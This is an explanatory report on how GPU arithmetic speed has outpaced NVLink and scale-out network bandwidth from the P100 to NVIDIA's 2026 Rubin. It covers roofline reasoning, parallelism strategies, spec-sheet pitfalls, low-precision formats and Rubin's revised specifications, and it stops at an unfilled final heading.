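# Compute-to-bandwidth ratios across GPU generations, and whether interconnects can keep pace with AI models

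## What the ratio measures and why it matters

Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised chips at once. Each chip works on one part of the job, and the chips exchange intermediate results many times a second, so the speed of a cluster depends on its wiring as well as its processors. The compute-to-bandwidth ratio is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to send one byte to another chip.

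The ratio of compute to bandwidth has been rising. Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025), from a Stanford laboratory, compares NVIDIA's A100 chip of 2020 with its B200 of 2024. Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers became 7.2 times faster and the chip's own memory 5.1 times faster, but the links between chips in one server became only 3 times faster and the links between servers only 2 times faster. If that continues, adding chips could eventually do little to speed up training a large model or serving it to users. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* explains that extra chips shorten the computation but add communication, and that they help little once communication takes longer than computation. Whether a given model reaches that point depends on the model and its software as well as on the hardware.

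### A chip, its memory and its two networks

An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large matrices. NVIDIA's accelerators are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they began as chips for drawing video games. *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a modern GPU as basically a collection of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, connected to a stick of fast memory. The H100, the example used throughout this section, has 132 such cores. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication, and together the cores perform about 989 trillion of them per second on 16-bit numbers, written as 989 TFLOP/s.

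The fast memory is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. It holds the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), the activations (intermediate results) and, in training, the gradients (the corrections to the weights). An H100 has 80 GB of HBM and can read it at 3.35 TB/s.

A single H100 has too little memory to train a large model. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, and training it takes at least 700 GB for the weights and optimizer data alone. That requires nine H100s, not counting the memory needed for activations. Time is the harder constraint. At 40% of peak speed, one H100 would need about 500 years to train the model on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), while 4,096 H100s would need about 45 days.

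Two networks connect the chips. The scale-up network uses very fast links to connect a limited group of chips, called the scale-up domain. NVIDIA calls its links NVLink, and its switches let every chip in the group reach every other in one hop. The domain has 8 chips in an H100 server and 72 in the newer NVL72 racks. The scale-out network uses InfiniBand or Ethernet to connect servers or racks into a cluster. Finn's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that* traces the names to an old choice in buying servers, between a bigger machine (scale up) and more machines (scale out). An H100 can send 450 GB/s over NVLink and 50 GB/s over InfiniBand, so the same message takes nine times as long to reach a chip in another server.

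### The roofline argument

The compute-to-bandwidth ratio is a chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its one-way link bandwidth. For an H100 on NVLink, it is 989 trillion FLOP/s divided by 450 billion bytes per second, or about 2,200 FLOP per byte. The corresponding measure for a job is its workload FLOP per byte, the number of operations it performs for each byte it sends to other chips. Engineers usually call this arithmetic intensity.

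Computation time is the number of operations divided by FLOP/s, and communication time is the number of bytes divided by bandwidth. Comparing the two shows which resource limits speed. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* explains that a chip can usually compute and communicate at once. A step takes as long as the larger of the two times if they overlap perfectly, and as long as their sum if they don't overlap at all. The sum is at most twice the larger time, so the perfect-overlap estimate is off by at most a factor of two.

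Communication is the slower part when

operations ÷ FLOP/s < bytes ÷ bandwidth,

which rearranges to

operations ÷ bytes < FLOP/s ÷ bandwidth.

A job is communication-bound when its FLOP per byte falls below the hardware's ratio. Even if communication and computation overlap perfectly, the job then reaches only a fraction of peak speed, equal to its FLOP per byte divided by the hardware's ratio. A graph of speed against FLOP per byte is called a "roofline" because the line rises steadily up to the hardware's ratio, then stays flat at peak speed.

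In a small example adapted from the same chapter, two H100s multiply a batch of activations with 4,096 rows and 8,192 columns by an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix. Each chip takes half of the columns and the matching half of the weights, performs about 275 billion operations, and produces a partial sum for every entry of the result. It then has to send the other chip all of these partial sums, which take up 67 MB as 16-bit numbers. The arithmetic takes 0.28 milliseconds and the transfer takes 0.15. The whole job takes 0.43 milliseconds if the chips wait until the end to send their results, but close to 0.28 if they send finished rows while working on later ones. The links can keep up because the workload performs 4,096 FLOP per byte sent, well above the H100's ratio of 2,200.

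When the two chips are in different servers, the message takes 1.34 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units sit idle about four fifths of the time.

Faster arithmetic can also make a job communication-bound. If the next chip doubles its FLOP/s and keeps the same NVLink, the arithmetic drops to 0.14 milliseconds while the message still takes 0.15. Doubling FLOP/s again would not speed up the job unless somebody also improved the links or changed the job. "Stall" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the job keeps running at the speed of the links.

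Changing the job can reduce the communication needed per operation, but adding rows would not do so here, because it increases arithmetic and message bytes in equal proportion. Lengthening the shared dimension (the 8,192 columns that the chips divide between them) does help, because each entry of the result then takes more operations but still requires sending only one partial sum. A model can therefore need less link bandwidth per operation as it grows.

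The same reasoning applies to the path between a chip's cores and its own memory, and writers often use "arithmetic intensity" for both. The thresholds are far apart:

| Path from an H100 | Bandwidth | FLOP per byte needed, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Own memory (HBM) | 3,350 GB/s | 295 |
| Scale-up network (NVLink) | 450 GB/s | 2,200 |
| Scale-out network (InfiniBand) | 50 GB/s | 19,800 |

The compute-to-memory ratio matters most in serving. A model that writes text one token at a time must reread its weights from memory for each token, and it does little arithmetic with them unless it processes many users' tokens together. An H100 needs roughly 300 tokens at a time to keep its cores busy. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran language models on an Intel CPU, one request at a time. GPT-2, which generates text token by token, was much slower than BERT-Base, which processes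 all its tokens at once, although the two need about the same number of operations. The paper's term "memory wall" covers links between chips as well as memory, but this experiment used a single processor, so it did not test those links. The two limits need separate evidence, since a job that is waiting for its own memory gains nothing from a faster network.

### Splitting a model over many chips

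Most traffic between chips consists of collective operations, in which every chip in a group takes part. In an all-reduce, as NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* defines it, every chip supplies an array of the same length and receives the entry-by-entry combination of all the arrays, usually their sum. The two-chip example above was a very small all-reduce. In an all-to-all, each chip splits its data into pieces and sends a different piece to every other chip.

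An all-reduce is equivalent to a reduce-scatter, which leaves each chip with one block of the finished sum, followed by an all-gather, in which the chips share their blocks (AMD, *Collective Operations*). Each chip sends a little under twice the size of the array, and that amount hardly changes as the group grows. An all-to-all slows down more when it extends beyond the scale-up domain. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that spreading one from a single H100 server to two makes it more than four times slower.

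Which collectives a model needs depends on how its engineers divide it, and they have four main ways of doing so.

Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, its own copy of the model and a different share of the training text. Each copy computes its own gradients, and an all-reduce then sums them so that all copies make the same update. The amount of data exchanged depends on the number of weights, not on how much text each copy has processed, so giving each copy more text per exchange reduces communication relative to computation. Some variants save memory by storing each weight on only one chip and gathering the weights when a layer needs them. Serving involves no gradients, so separate copies can answer separate users without exchanging data.

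Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across several chips, which compute each layer together. The chips must exchange activations in every layer before the next one can start. This creates heavy traffic when there is little else to compute, so engineers mostly keep tensor parallelism inside one scale-up domain.

Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to different chips. Each chip sends very little data, only the activations at the boundary between its layers and the next chip's. In training, however, a batch passes forward through the chips and then back, because the chips compute gradients from the last layer to the first. Later chips idle at the start and again at the end, and the first chip idles in between while it waits for the batch to return. Engineers split each batch into microbatches to shorten these gaps, but a chip still cannot send off its summed gradients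 until the last microbatch has come back through it. The scheduling code is also hard to write and maintain.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. In each MoE layer, one all-to-all exchange sends the tokens' activations to the chips that hold their experts, and another returns the results. The destinations depend on the text, so the load on a given link varies from batch to batch.

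Large training runs combine these methods. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s with 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its MoE model V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink, using 64-way expert, 16-way pipeline and 2-way data parallelism. A model's FLOP per byte therefore depends on how the work is split across GPUs, and it differs between the scale-up and scale-out networks.

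### Reading a specification sheet

Ratios computed from published figures can easily be wrong by a factor of two, because manufacturers' conventions vary from one line of a spec sheet to the next.

Sources report bandwidth in different ways. NVIDIA lists the H100's NVLink at 900 GB/s, which adds both directions together. Lockwood's technical notes on supercomputer hardware list 25 GB/s per direction for each of the chip's 18 links, so the chip can send at most 450 GB/s. Network equipment makers quote one direction, in bits. The 800 Gb/s InfiniBand port that serves each GPU in NVIDIA's DGX GB300 rack therefore carries 100 GB/s each way. Some sources give the bandwidth of a whole server. For example, 400 GB/s out of an eight-GPU H100 server is 50 GB/s per GPU.

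NVIDIA's headline 16-bit rate for the H100, 1,979 TFLOP/s, carries an asterisk because it assumes sparsity. The chip reaches that rate only when two of every four weights in a matrix are zero, in a pattern that lets it skip them. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) remark in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that no one uses this feature. The dense rate, for ordinary matrices, is 989 TFLOP/s. Dividing it by the one-way bandwidth of 450 GB/s gives the correct ratio, about 2,200 FLOPs per byte. Dividing the sparse rate by the two-way bandwidth of 900 GB/s happens to give the same result, but combining the sparse rate with one-way bandwidth gives about 4,400, and the dense rate with two-way bandwidth gives about 1,100.

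Halving the advertised speed no longer reliably gives the dense speed, meaning the speed without sparsity. For a rack of its Blackwell Ultra chips, NVIDIA gives 1,440 PFLOP/s (a PFLOP/s is a thousand TFLOP/s) at 4 bits with sparsity and 1,080 without, and for its newest chip, Rubin, it gives 50 and 35. The labels can also conflict. One NVIDIA page for the Blackwell Ultra rack marks its 8-bit speed of 720 PFLOP/s as sparse, while the DGX GB300 page marks the same number as dense. The sparse label is more plausible, because 720 is exactly twice the sparse 16-bit figure and 8-bit arithmetic normally runs at twice the 16-bit rate. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the B200 at 2.25 PFLOP/s and its successor, the B300, at 5, but this apparent doubling comes almost entirely from comparing a dense number with a sparse one.

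The number format matters as much. NVIDIA explains that 8-bit numbers on an H100 take half the storage of 16-bit ones and double the throughput. The hardware's ratio on NVLink therefore doubles to about 4,400 FLOP per byte. If the chips also send their messages in 8-bit numbers, the workload's FLOP per byte doubles too, and the balance is unchanged. If the messages stay at 16 bits, communication takes twice as long relative to computation. The speedup from 16 to 8 bits can also exceed twofold. Rubin's dense speed is 4 PFLOP/s at 16 bits and 17.5 at 8 bits, so a ratio quoted for Rubin means little without its format.

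Per-GPU figures also depend on what counts as one GPU. Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain two large pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package. In 2025 NVIDIA announced that it would count dies from Rubin onwards, so a rack of 72 packages would have been called "NVL144", but in January 2026, as Lockwood records, it went back to NVL72. NVIDIA also sells "superchips" that hold two GPU packages and a general-purpose processor. The GB200 superchip's NVLink bandwidth of 3.6 TB/s, counting both directions, is shared by two GPUs, so each has 1.8 TB/s. NVIDIA's June 2026 Rubin datasheet lists the same 3.6 TB/s for one GPU. NVIDIA called the datasheet's numbers preliminary, and its later product page lowers NVLink bandwidth to 3 TB/s and memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s, with arithmetic throughput unchanged. This revision alone raises Rubin's ratio of compute to NVLink bandwidth by a fifth.

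All of these are peak figures, and real systems fall short of them. An H100 or B200 usually reaches 80 to 85% of its rated FLOP/s, and it is hard to get more than about 370 of the rated 450 GB/s (82%) out of an H100's NVLink. For very large messages, the two shortfalls roughly cancel and the ratio stays about the same. For smaller messages, the ratio rises because the achieved bandwidth is lower. In an all-reduce of 58 MB, about the size of one chip's slice of a large weight matrix in Llama 3 70B, How To Scale Your Model puts the achieved speed at only around 150 GB/s. At that speed, a job needs more than 5,000 FLOP per byte to keep the chip busy, compared with 2,200 at peak rates.

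Much of the shortfall comes from latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, which is roughly the same for small and large messages. Bandwidth is the rate at which data flows after that delay. A wider link increases bandwidth but does not reduce latency, which Gholami and colleagues note has been even harder to improve. The compute-to-bandwidth ratio does not include latency, so a job that sends many small messages can wait on the network even when its FLOP per byte is well above the hardware's ratio.

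## Compute and NVLink bandwidth from P100 to Rubin

NVIDIA introduced NVLink in 2016 with the P100 GPU. A 2026 Rubin GPU performs about 190 times as many 16-bit operations per second as a P100 and sends data over NVLink about 19 times as fast, so the compute-to-bandwidth ratio at 16 bits has risen tenfold. Most of that rise happened by 2022. Since then, NVLink has nearly kept up with 16-bit arithmetic, but NVIDIA has sped up 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic much more.

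The table below combines dense compute speeds and one-way NVLink bandwidths per GPU package, from NVIDIA's published specifications. Ratios are in FLOP per byte.

| GPU | Year | 16-bit TFLOP/s | 8-bit TFLOP/s | 4-bit TFLOP/s | NVLink, GB/s | Ratio, 16-bit | Ratio, 8-bit | Ratio, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | – | – | 80 | 265 | – | – |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | – | – | 150 | 830 | – | – |
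| A100 | 2020 | 312 | – | – | 300 | 1,040 | – | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 450 | 2,200 | 4,400 | – |
| GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 900 | 2,800 | 5,600 | 11,100 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 900 | 2,800 | 5,600 | 16,700 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1,500 | 2,700 | 11,700 | 23,300 |

The GB200 and GB300 rows describe the GPUs in NVL72 racks. NVIDIA also sells the same silicon for eight-GPU servers as the B200 and B300. These have about 10% less arithmetic speed and the same NVLink bandwidth, so their ratios are about 10% lower, or 2,500 at 16 bits. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point format. It can multiply 8-bit integers at twice its 16-bit speed, but engineers use 8-bit integers mostly for serving models.

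### Tensor cores and faster wires, 2016 to 2022

Before NVLink, GPUs in a server exchanged data over PCIe, the general-purpose connection for expansion cards, at about 16 GB/s each way. The P100 had four NVLink connections of 20 GB/s each way, for a total of 80 GB/s. It had 3,584 simple cores, each of which could do two 16-bit multiplications and two additions per clock cycle. At 1.48 billion cycles per second, that makes 21.2 TFLOP/s, or 265 FLOP per byte of NVLink bandwidth. This is lower than the H100's ratio of compute to memory bandwidth.

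The V100 brought the largest jump in the table. NVIDIA added tensor cores, circuits that multiply two small matrices and add the result to a third in one operation. On the V100 the matrices are 4 by 4, so one tensor core performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle. The chip has 640 tensor cores running at 1.53 GHz, which gives 125 TFLOP/s, nearly six times the P100's speed. NVIDIA also nearly doubled NVLink bandwidth by raising the number of links from four to six and the speed of each from 20 to 25 GB/s, but the ratio of compute to bandwidth still tripled in a year.

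Later generations enlarged the tensor cores. At 16-bit precision, each core performs 512 operations per cycle on an A100 and 1,024 on an H100. Higher clock speeds contributed little to the growth in compute. From the P100 to the H100, the whole chip's operations per cycle rose about 38-fold, while its clock speed rose by a quarter.

NVIDIA increased arithmetic throughput by packing more circuits onto the chip, but it increased NVLink bandwidth through faster signalling. The number of links rose from four on the P100 to 12 on the A100 and 18 on the H100, but each link became narrower. A P100 or V100 link uses eight pairs of wires in each direction, an A100 link uses four and an H100 link uses two. The total number of wires leaving the chip was therefore about the same in 2022 as in 2016, with 32 pairs each way on the P100, 48 on the V100 and A100, and 36 on the H100. Over the same period,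 the data rate of each pair rose from 20 Gb/s on the P100 to 25 on the V100, 50 on the A100 and 100 on the H100.

The H100 also introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and from then on a GPU had more than one compute-to-bandwidth ratio.

### Blackwell and Rubin

The Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, put two large dies in one package and again doubled the signalling rate, to 200 Gb/s per pair. 16-bit arithmetic was 2.5 times as fast as on the H100 and NVLink bandwidth doubled, so the compute-to-bandwidth ratio rose by about a quarter. Blackwell also added a 4-bit format that runs at four times the 16-bit speed. A year later, NVIDIA raised dense 4-bit speed by half in the GB300 but left NVLink bandwidth and the other two speeds in the table unchanged.

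Rubin's compute gains depend much more on the number format. Its dense speed is 1.6 times the GB200's at 16 bits and 3.5 times at both 8 and 4 bits, while its NVLink bandwidth is 1.67 times as high. The ratio of compute to NVLink bandwidth therefore fell slightly at 16 bits and roughly doubled at 8 and 4 bits. NVIDIA's technical description of the Rubin platform lists 336 billion transistors, against 208 billion for Blackwell. This is also a 1.6-fold increase, so 16-bit speed grew in line with the transistor count, while 8-bit speed grew by more than twice that factor.

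Single headline multiples for Rubin obscure this difference. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a blog post on the new rack, reports NVIDIA's claim that FLOP/s increased by 1.6 to 5 times. The lower figure matches the 16-bit gain, and the upper matches the ratio of Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s for 4-bit inference to Blackwell's 10. The 50 PFLOP/s is a sparse figure that Rubin reaches only with what NVIDIA calls adaptive compression, a hardware feature for inference. At the January launch, Tom's Hardware reported both the fivefold gain for inference and a 3.5-fold gain for 4-bit training, which is the one to use in a dense ratio.

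In scientific computing, which often uses 64-bit numbers, the ratio of compute to NVLink bandwidth has fallen. NVIDIA lists 34 TFLOP/s of ordinary (non-matrix) 64-bit arithmetic for Hopper, 40 for Blackwell and 33 for Rubin. Dividing by NVLink bandwidth gives 76 FLOP per byte on Hopper, 44 on Blackwell and 22 on Rubin. A weather or physics simulation that relies on this arithmetic has more than three times as much link bandwidth per operation on Rubin as it had on Hopper in 2022. Part of the growing gap in AI therefore comes from NVIDIA's choice of which arithmetic to speed up.

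Shorter number formats can increase a GPU's computing speed more than the rate at which its links carry numbers. The circuitry of a multiplier shrinks roughly with the square of the length of the numbers it multiplies, so halving the length can make room for more than twice as many multipliers. Halving the length lets a link carry exactly twice as many numbers per second. The rest of a tensor core shrinks less than its multipliers, which is one reason Hopper and the first Blackwell chips only doubled their speed with each halving. Rubin's speed much more than doubles from 16 to 8 bits.

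### Counting numbers instead of bytes

FLOP per byte exaggerates the effect of shorter number formats if the numbers sent between GPUs are shortened too. FLOP per number sent corrects for this. It equals FLOP per byte multiplied by the size of one number, which is 2 bytes at 16 bits, 1 byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits.

| GPU | FLOP per number sent, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
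| P100 | 530 | – | – |
| V100 | 1,700 | – | – |
| A100 | 2,100 | – | – |
| H100 | 4,400 | 4,400 | – |
| GB200 | 5,600 | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| GB300 | 5,600 | 5,600 | 8,300 |
| Rubin | 5,300 | 11,700 | 11,700 |

On the H100 and the GB200, the value is the same in every format, so converting a whole job to a shorter format, including its messages, makes it faster without making it more dependent on the network.

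The GB300 was the first to break this pattern, but only at 4 bits. Rubin breaks it at 8 bits, where arithmetic runs 4.4 times as fast as at 16 bits but the link carries only twice as many numbers. Arithmetic speed still doubles at Rubin's other steps, including the step from TF32 (a format for numbers stored in 32 bits, which NVIDIA lists at 2 PFLOP/s) to 16 bits. A job that stays at 16 bits therefore needs slightly fewer operations per number on Rubin than on the GB200, and a job at 8 or 4 bits needs about twice as many.

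NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores an 8-bit scale factor with every 16 numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. This raises the 4-bit values in the table by an eighth.

The table below shows how the change affects the two-chip matrix multiplication from the previous section. Each chip performs about 275 billion operations and sends 33.5 million partial sums to the other, or 8,192 operations per number sent. The times for computation and communication are in microseconds and assume peak speed and no latency.

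| Arithmetic | Messages | GB200: computing | GB200: sending | Rubin: computing | Rubin: sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 110 | 75 | 69 | 45 |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | 55 | 37 | 16 | 22 |
| 8-bit | 16-bit | 55 | 75 | 16 | 45 |
| 4-bit | 4-bit | 27 | 19 | 8 | 11 |
| 4-bit | 16-bit | 27 | 75 | 8 | 45 |

When arithmetic and messages use the same format, the GB200 spends longer computing than sending, so it can hide all of its communication. Rubin can hide all of its communication only at 16 bits. At 8 bits, its arithmetic takes 16 microseconds and its messages take 22, so even with perfect overlap the chip reaches about 70% of its peak speed.

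Rubin finishes sooner than the GB200 in every row, but its high compute-to-bandwidth ratio leaves some of its additional arithmetic unused. In the 8-bit row it is about 2.4 times as fast as the GB200, although its arithmetic is 3.5 times as fast. In the rows that combine low-precision arithmetic with 16-bit messages, the links limit both chips, and Rubin's advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.67, exactly the improvement in NVLink bandwidth.

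These mixed rows are realistic because engineers often send partial sums at 16 bits even when the matrix multiplication used a shorter format. Partial sums from different chips have to be added together, and rounding each one to 8 or 4 bits first introduces errors that can accumulate over many layers. In such jobs, each generation of faster short-format arithmetic raises the number of operations needed per number sent, including on Hopper and Blackwell.

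### Which formats training uses

Training in 2026 uses 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and few jobs use only one of these lengths. Meta trained Llama 3 at 16 bits. Moonshot AI kept the arithmetic of its 2025 model Kimi K2 at 16 bits because early tests suggested that 8-bit arithmetic might reduce quality. It used 8-bit numbers only to store some activations. DeepSeek performed most of V3's matrix multiplications at 8 bits in 2024. Most of the public evidence on 4-bit training comes from NVIDIA itself. In 2025 the company trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens using 4-bit arithmetic and found the model about as accurate as an 8-bit version. It then used 4-bit arithmetic for most of the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-weight model released in 2026.

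Companies that keep their models closed rarely publish their training formats, so these examples can't establish how common each format is at the largest scale. NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin label the 4-bit and 8-bit speeds as training figures but not the 16-bit speed, which indicates that NVIDIA expects training to use the lower-precision formats. A company that trained entirely at 16 bits on Rubin would get less than a quarter of the chip's 8-bit speed.

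Training runs described as "8-bit" still do some work at higher precision. DeepSeek used higher precision for attention (the part of a model that relates tokens to one another), the choice of experts and several smaller components. In NVIDIA's 4-bit run, about 15% of the large matrix layers stayed at 16 bits. Such work matters more on Rubin than on earlier chips because Rubin's 16-bit arithmetic is much slower than its 8-bit arithmetic.

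Suppose that 85% of a job's operations run at 8 bits and 15% at 16 bits. Its average speed is then

1 ÷ (0.85 ÷ 8-bit speed + 0.15 ÷ 16-bit speed).

For Rubin this comes to 11.6 PFLOP/s, well below the 17.5 PFLOP/s it reaches at 8 bits alone, and the 16-bit operations take up 44% of the computing time. The compute-to-bandwidth ratio for this mixture is about 7,700 FLOP per byte, up from about 4,800 on the GB200. That is a 1.6-fold increase, compared with 2.1-fold for a job entirely at 8 bits. If 85% of the operations run at 4 bits instead, Rubin's ratio rises a further 1.4-fold, to about 10,800. The doubling in the main table is an upper limit for jobs that mix formats in this way, and a job with more 16-bit work would see a smaller increase.

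The more bytes each number takes up in a message, the more operations a GPU must perform per number sent to stay busy. When DeepSeek trained V3, its chips sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers but returned the results at 16 bits, for an average of 1.5 bytes per number. At that average, and with 8-bit arithmetic, a Rubin GPU would have to perform 17,500 operations per number sent to stay busy, and an H100 would have to perform 6,600.

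DeepSeek's run is also some evidence that engineers can work with a ratio like Rubin's if they design the model and the training software around it. The H800, which NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules, has the arithmetic throughput of an H100 but only 200 GB/s of one-way NVLink bandwidth. Its ratio at 8 bits is about 9,900 FLOP per byte, not far below Rubin's 11,700. DeepSeek trained a leading model on this hardware by avoiding tensor parallelism, which puts the heaviest load on NVLink, and by writing its own communication software. A job written for a GB200 might still run inefficiently on Rubin without changes.

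### The revision of Rubin's specification

Rubin's ratios would have been lower under the specification NVIDIA first published. NVIDIA's January 2026 launch announcement, reprinted in Signal Integrity Journal, listed 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU, counting both directions. By late October, the figure on the product page was down to 3 TB/s. The older figure still circulates because NVIDIA also published it on its NVLink page, with a note that the specifications were preliminary.

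| Rubin GPU | January 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, one way | 1,800 GB/s | 1,500 GB/s |
| FLOP per byte over NVLink, 16-bit | 2,200 | 2,700 |
| FLOP per byte over NVLink, 8-bit | 9,700 | 11,700 |
| FLOP per byte over NVLink, 4-bit | 19,400 | 23,300 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| FLOP per byte from memory, 8-bit | 800 | 910 |

With the January figures, Rubin's 16-bit ratio would have been a fifth lower than the GB200's and about the same as the H100's. With the October figures, it is only 4% lower than the GB200's. The revision also raised Rubin's 8-bit ratio from 1.75 to 2.1 times the GB200's, but most of the increase over the GB200 was already part of the original design.

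This weakens a claim in NVIDIA's description of the chip. When NVLink was still at 3.6 TB/s, NVIDIA wrote that Rubin eliminates bottlenecks in the scale-up network, so that communication doesn't limit utilization as models grow. But Rubin's dense 4-bit arithmetic was 3.5 times as fast as the GB200's, and its NVLink only twice as fast. A 4-bit job with just enough NVLink bandwidth to keep a GB200's arithmetic units busy could have reached at most 57% of peak speed on Rubin as specified in January, and can reach at most 48% on the version NVIDIA now sells. The claim can hold only for jobs that had spare communication capacity on Blackwell or have been rewritten to communicate less.

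NVIDIA has explained the change in general terms. According to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), a company representative said the earlier numbers were preliminary targets for the architecture, and the final ones reflect what the system sustains in qualified volume production. The representative added that independent benchmarks had always used the production specifications, so their results still stand, and cited 30 times more performance per watt than the GB300 rack on AI agent workloads. Because these benchmarks measure the whole system, including its software and number formats, they can show that Rubin is much faster than its predecessor, but not how much the slower NVLink reduces its speed.

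The statement does not give a technical cause. Before the revision, SemiAnalysis wrote that NVIDIA, trying to match a competing AMD chip, had asked memory makers for speeds well above the industry standard for HBM4, the type of memory Rubin uses. The suppliers were struggling to reach those speeds, and SemiAnalysis expected the first shipments to achieve about 20 TB/s. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) reports that the speed per memory pin was cut from about 10.75 to 9.375 Gb/s.

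Slow memory chips can't explain the change to NVLink, however. Olšan, in *Ostuda krále umělé inteligence?*, an article for the Czech site Cnews, notes that NVIDIA designs the NVLink circuits itself. He considers cables and circuit boards an unlikely cause, because NVIDIA could shorten the connections or buy better parts without lowering the chip's specification. He suspects that the chip fell short of its design goals, or that NVIDIA set targets too high for the manufacturing process. He also finds the timing odd, since customers had received samples in February and NVIDIA had reported volume production by the end of May. His explanation is informed speculation that NVIDIA has not confirmed.

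NVIDIA lists up to 36 links per GPU for Rubin, twice as many as for Blackwell. At 3.6 TB/s, each link would have run at the same speed as Blackwell's. A total of 3 TB/s could mean that all 36 links run at five sixths of that speed, as Olšan assumes, or that 30 links run at full speed. The difference would matter for later chips, because slower links would point to a signalling problem, while fewer links might reflect manufacturing defects or a power limit.

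NVIDIA made larger cuts to the version of Rubin for eight-GPU servers. Olšan notes that training speed for the whole server also fell, from 280 to 270 PFLOP/s at 4 bits and from 140 to 130 PFLOP/s at 8 bits. NVLink bandwidth dropped to 3 TB/s per GPU, the same as in the rack. The 8-bit ratio is therefore about 10,800 FLOP per byte, slightly lower than in the rack because the arithmetic is slower.

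ServerNews reports that the revision raised one figure, each GPU's bandwidth to the scale-out network, from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s, again counting both directions. That is still less than a sixth of the revised NVLink bandwidth.

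## The network between racks and the size of the fast group

NVLink connects GPUs only within a server or rack, so a training run on thousands of GPUs also has to move data over the scale-out network. That network is slower than NVLink, but its bandwidth per GPU rose 32-fold from the P100 to Rubin, compared with 19-fold for NVLink. The number of GPUs in one scale-up domain also grew, from 8 to 72, and for some kinds of traffic this has mattered more than any change in link speed.

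The table covers NVIDIA's own servers and racks. Bandwidths are one-way and per GPU, and ratios are dense FLOP per byte sent over the scale-out network.

| System | Year | GPUs in domain | Scale-out, Gb/s | Scale-out, GB/s | Ratio, 16-bit | Ratio, 8-bit | NVLink ÷ scale-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 (P100) | 2016 | 8 | 50 | 6.25 | 3,400 | – | 13 |
| DGX-1 (V100) | 2017 | 8 | 50 | 6.25 | 20,000 | – | 24 |
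| DGX A100 | 2020 | 8 | 200 | 25 | 12,500 | – | 12 |
| DGX H100 | 2022 | 8 | 400 | 50 | 19,800 | 39,600 | 9 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 72 | 400 | 50 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 18 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 2025 | 72 | 800 | 100 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 9 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 72 | 1,600 | 200 | 20,000 | 87,500 | 7.5 |

At 16 bits, the ratio jumped with the V100 and has shown no steady trend since. The V100's tensor cores made arithmetic nearly six times faster, but NVIDIA gave its eight-GPU server the same four 100 Gb/s InfiniBand cards as the P100 version. The ratio peaked with the GB200, which had 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed but the same 400 Gb/s network card. Two doublings of network speed then brought it back to the V100's level. The trend therefore depends on the start and end years, since the ratio quadrupled from the A100 to the GB200 but did not change from the V100 to Rubin. Hazy Research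 correctly found that links between servers became only twice as fast from the A100 to the B200, but its comparison ends just before the network caught up.

The 8-bit ratio has risen. Rubin's is 2.2 times the H100's, though still below the GB200's.

Two of the five doublings in network bandwidth per GPU came after 2024, and the second, with Rubin, came entirely from adding network cards. A P100 had half of a 100 Gb/s card and a Rubin GPU has two 800 Gb/s ports, so the 32-fold increase combines eight times the port speed with four times as many ports per GPU. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72*, the port speed stayed at 800 Gb/s from the GB300 to Rubin, while the number of network cards per rack rose from 72 to 144. Each extra port needs its own cable and switch port.

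NVIDIA's technical description lists 1.6 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth per Rubin GPU, but its current product page lists 0.45 TB/s counting both directions, or 1.8 Tb/s each way. Over a whole rack, the difference is 14.4 Tb/s, which equals the combined capacity of the rack's 18 BlueField-4 cards at 800 Gb/s each. These cards, one per compute tray, handle storage, security and management. The increase from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s in October was therefore probably a change in what NVIDIA counts, and 1.6 Tb/s remains the better figure for traffic between GPUs.

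Rubin GPUs in eight-GPU servers appear to get half as much network bandwidth as those in the rack. NVIDIA's June datasheet lists 1.6 TB/s for the whole server, which is 800 Gb/s per GPU each way if the figure counts both directions, as the rack's does. At that bandwidth, the ratio is about 40,000 FLOP per byte at 16 bits, twice the rack's.

### Effective bandwidth and domain size

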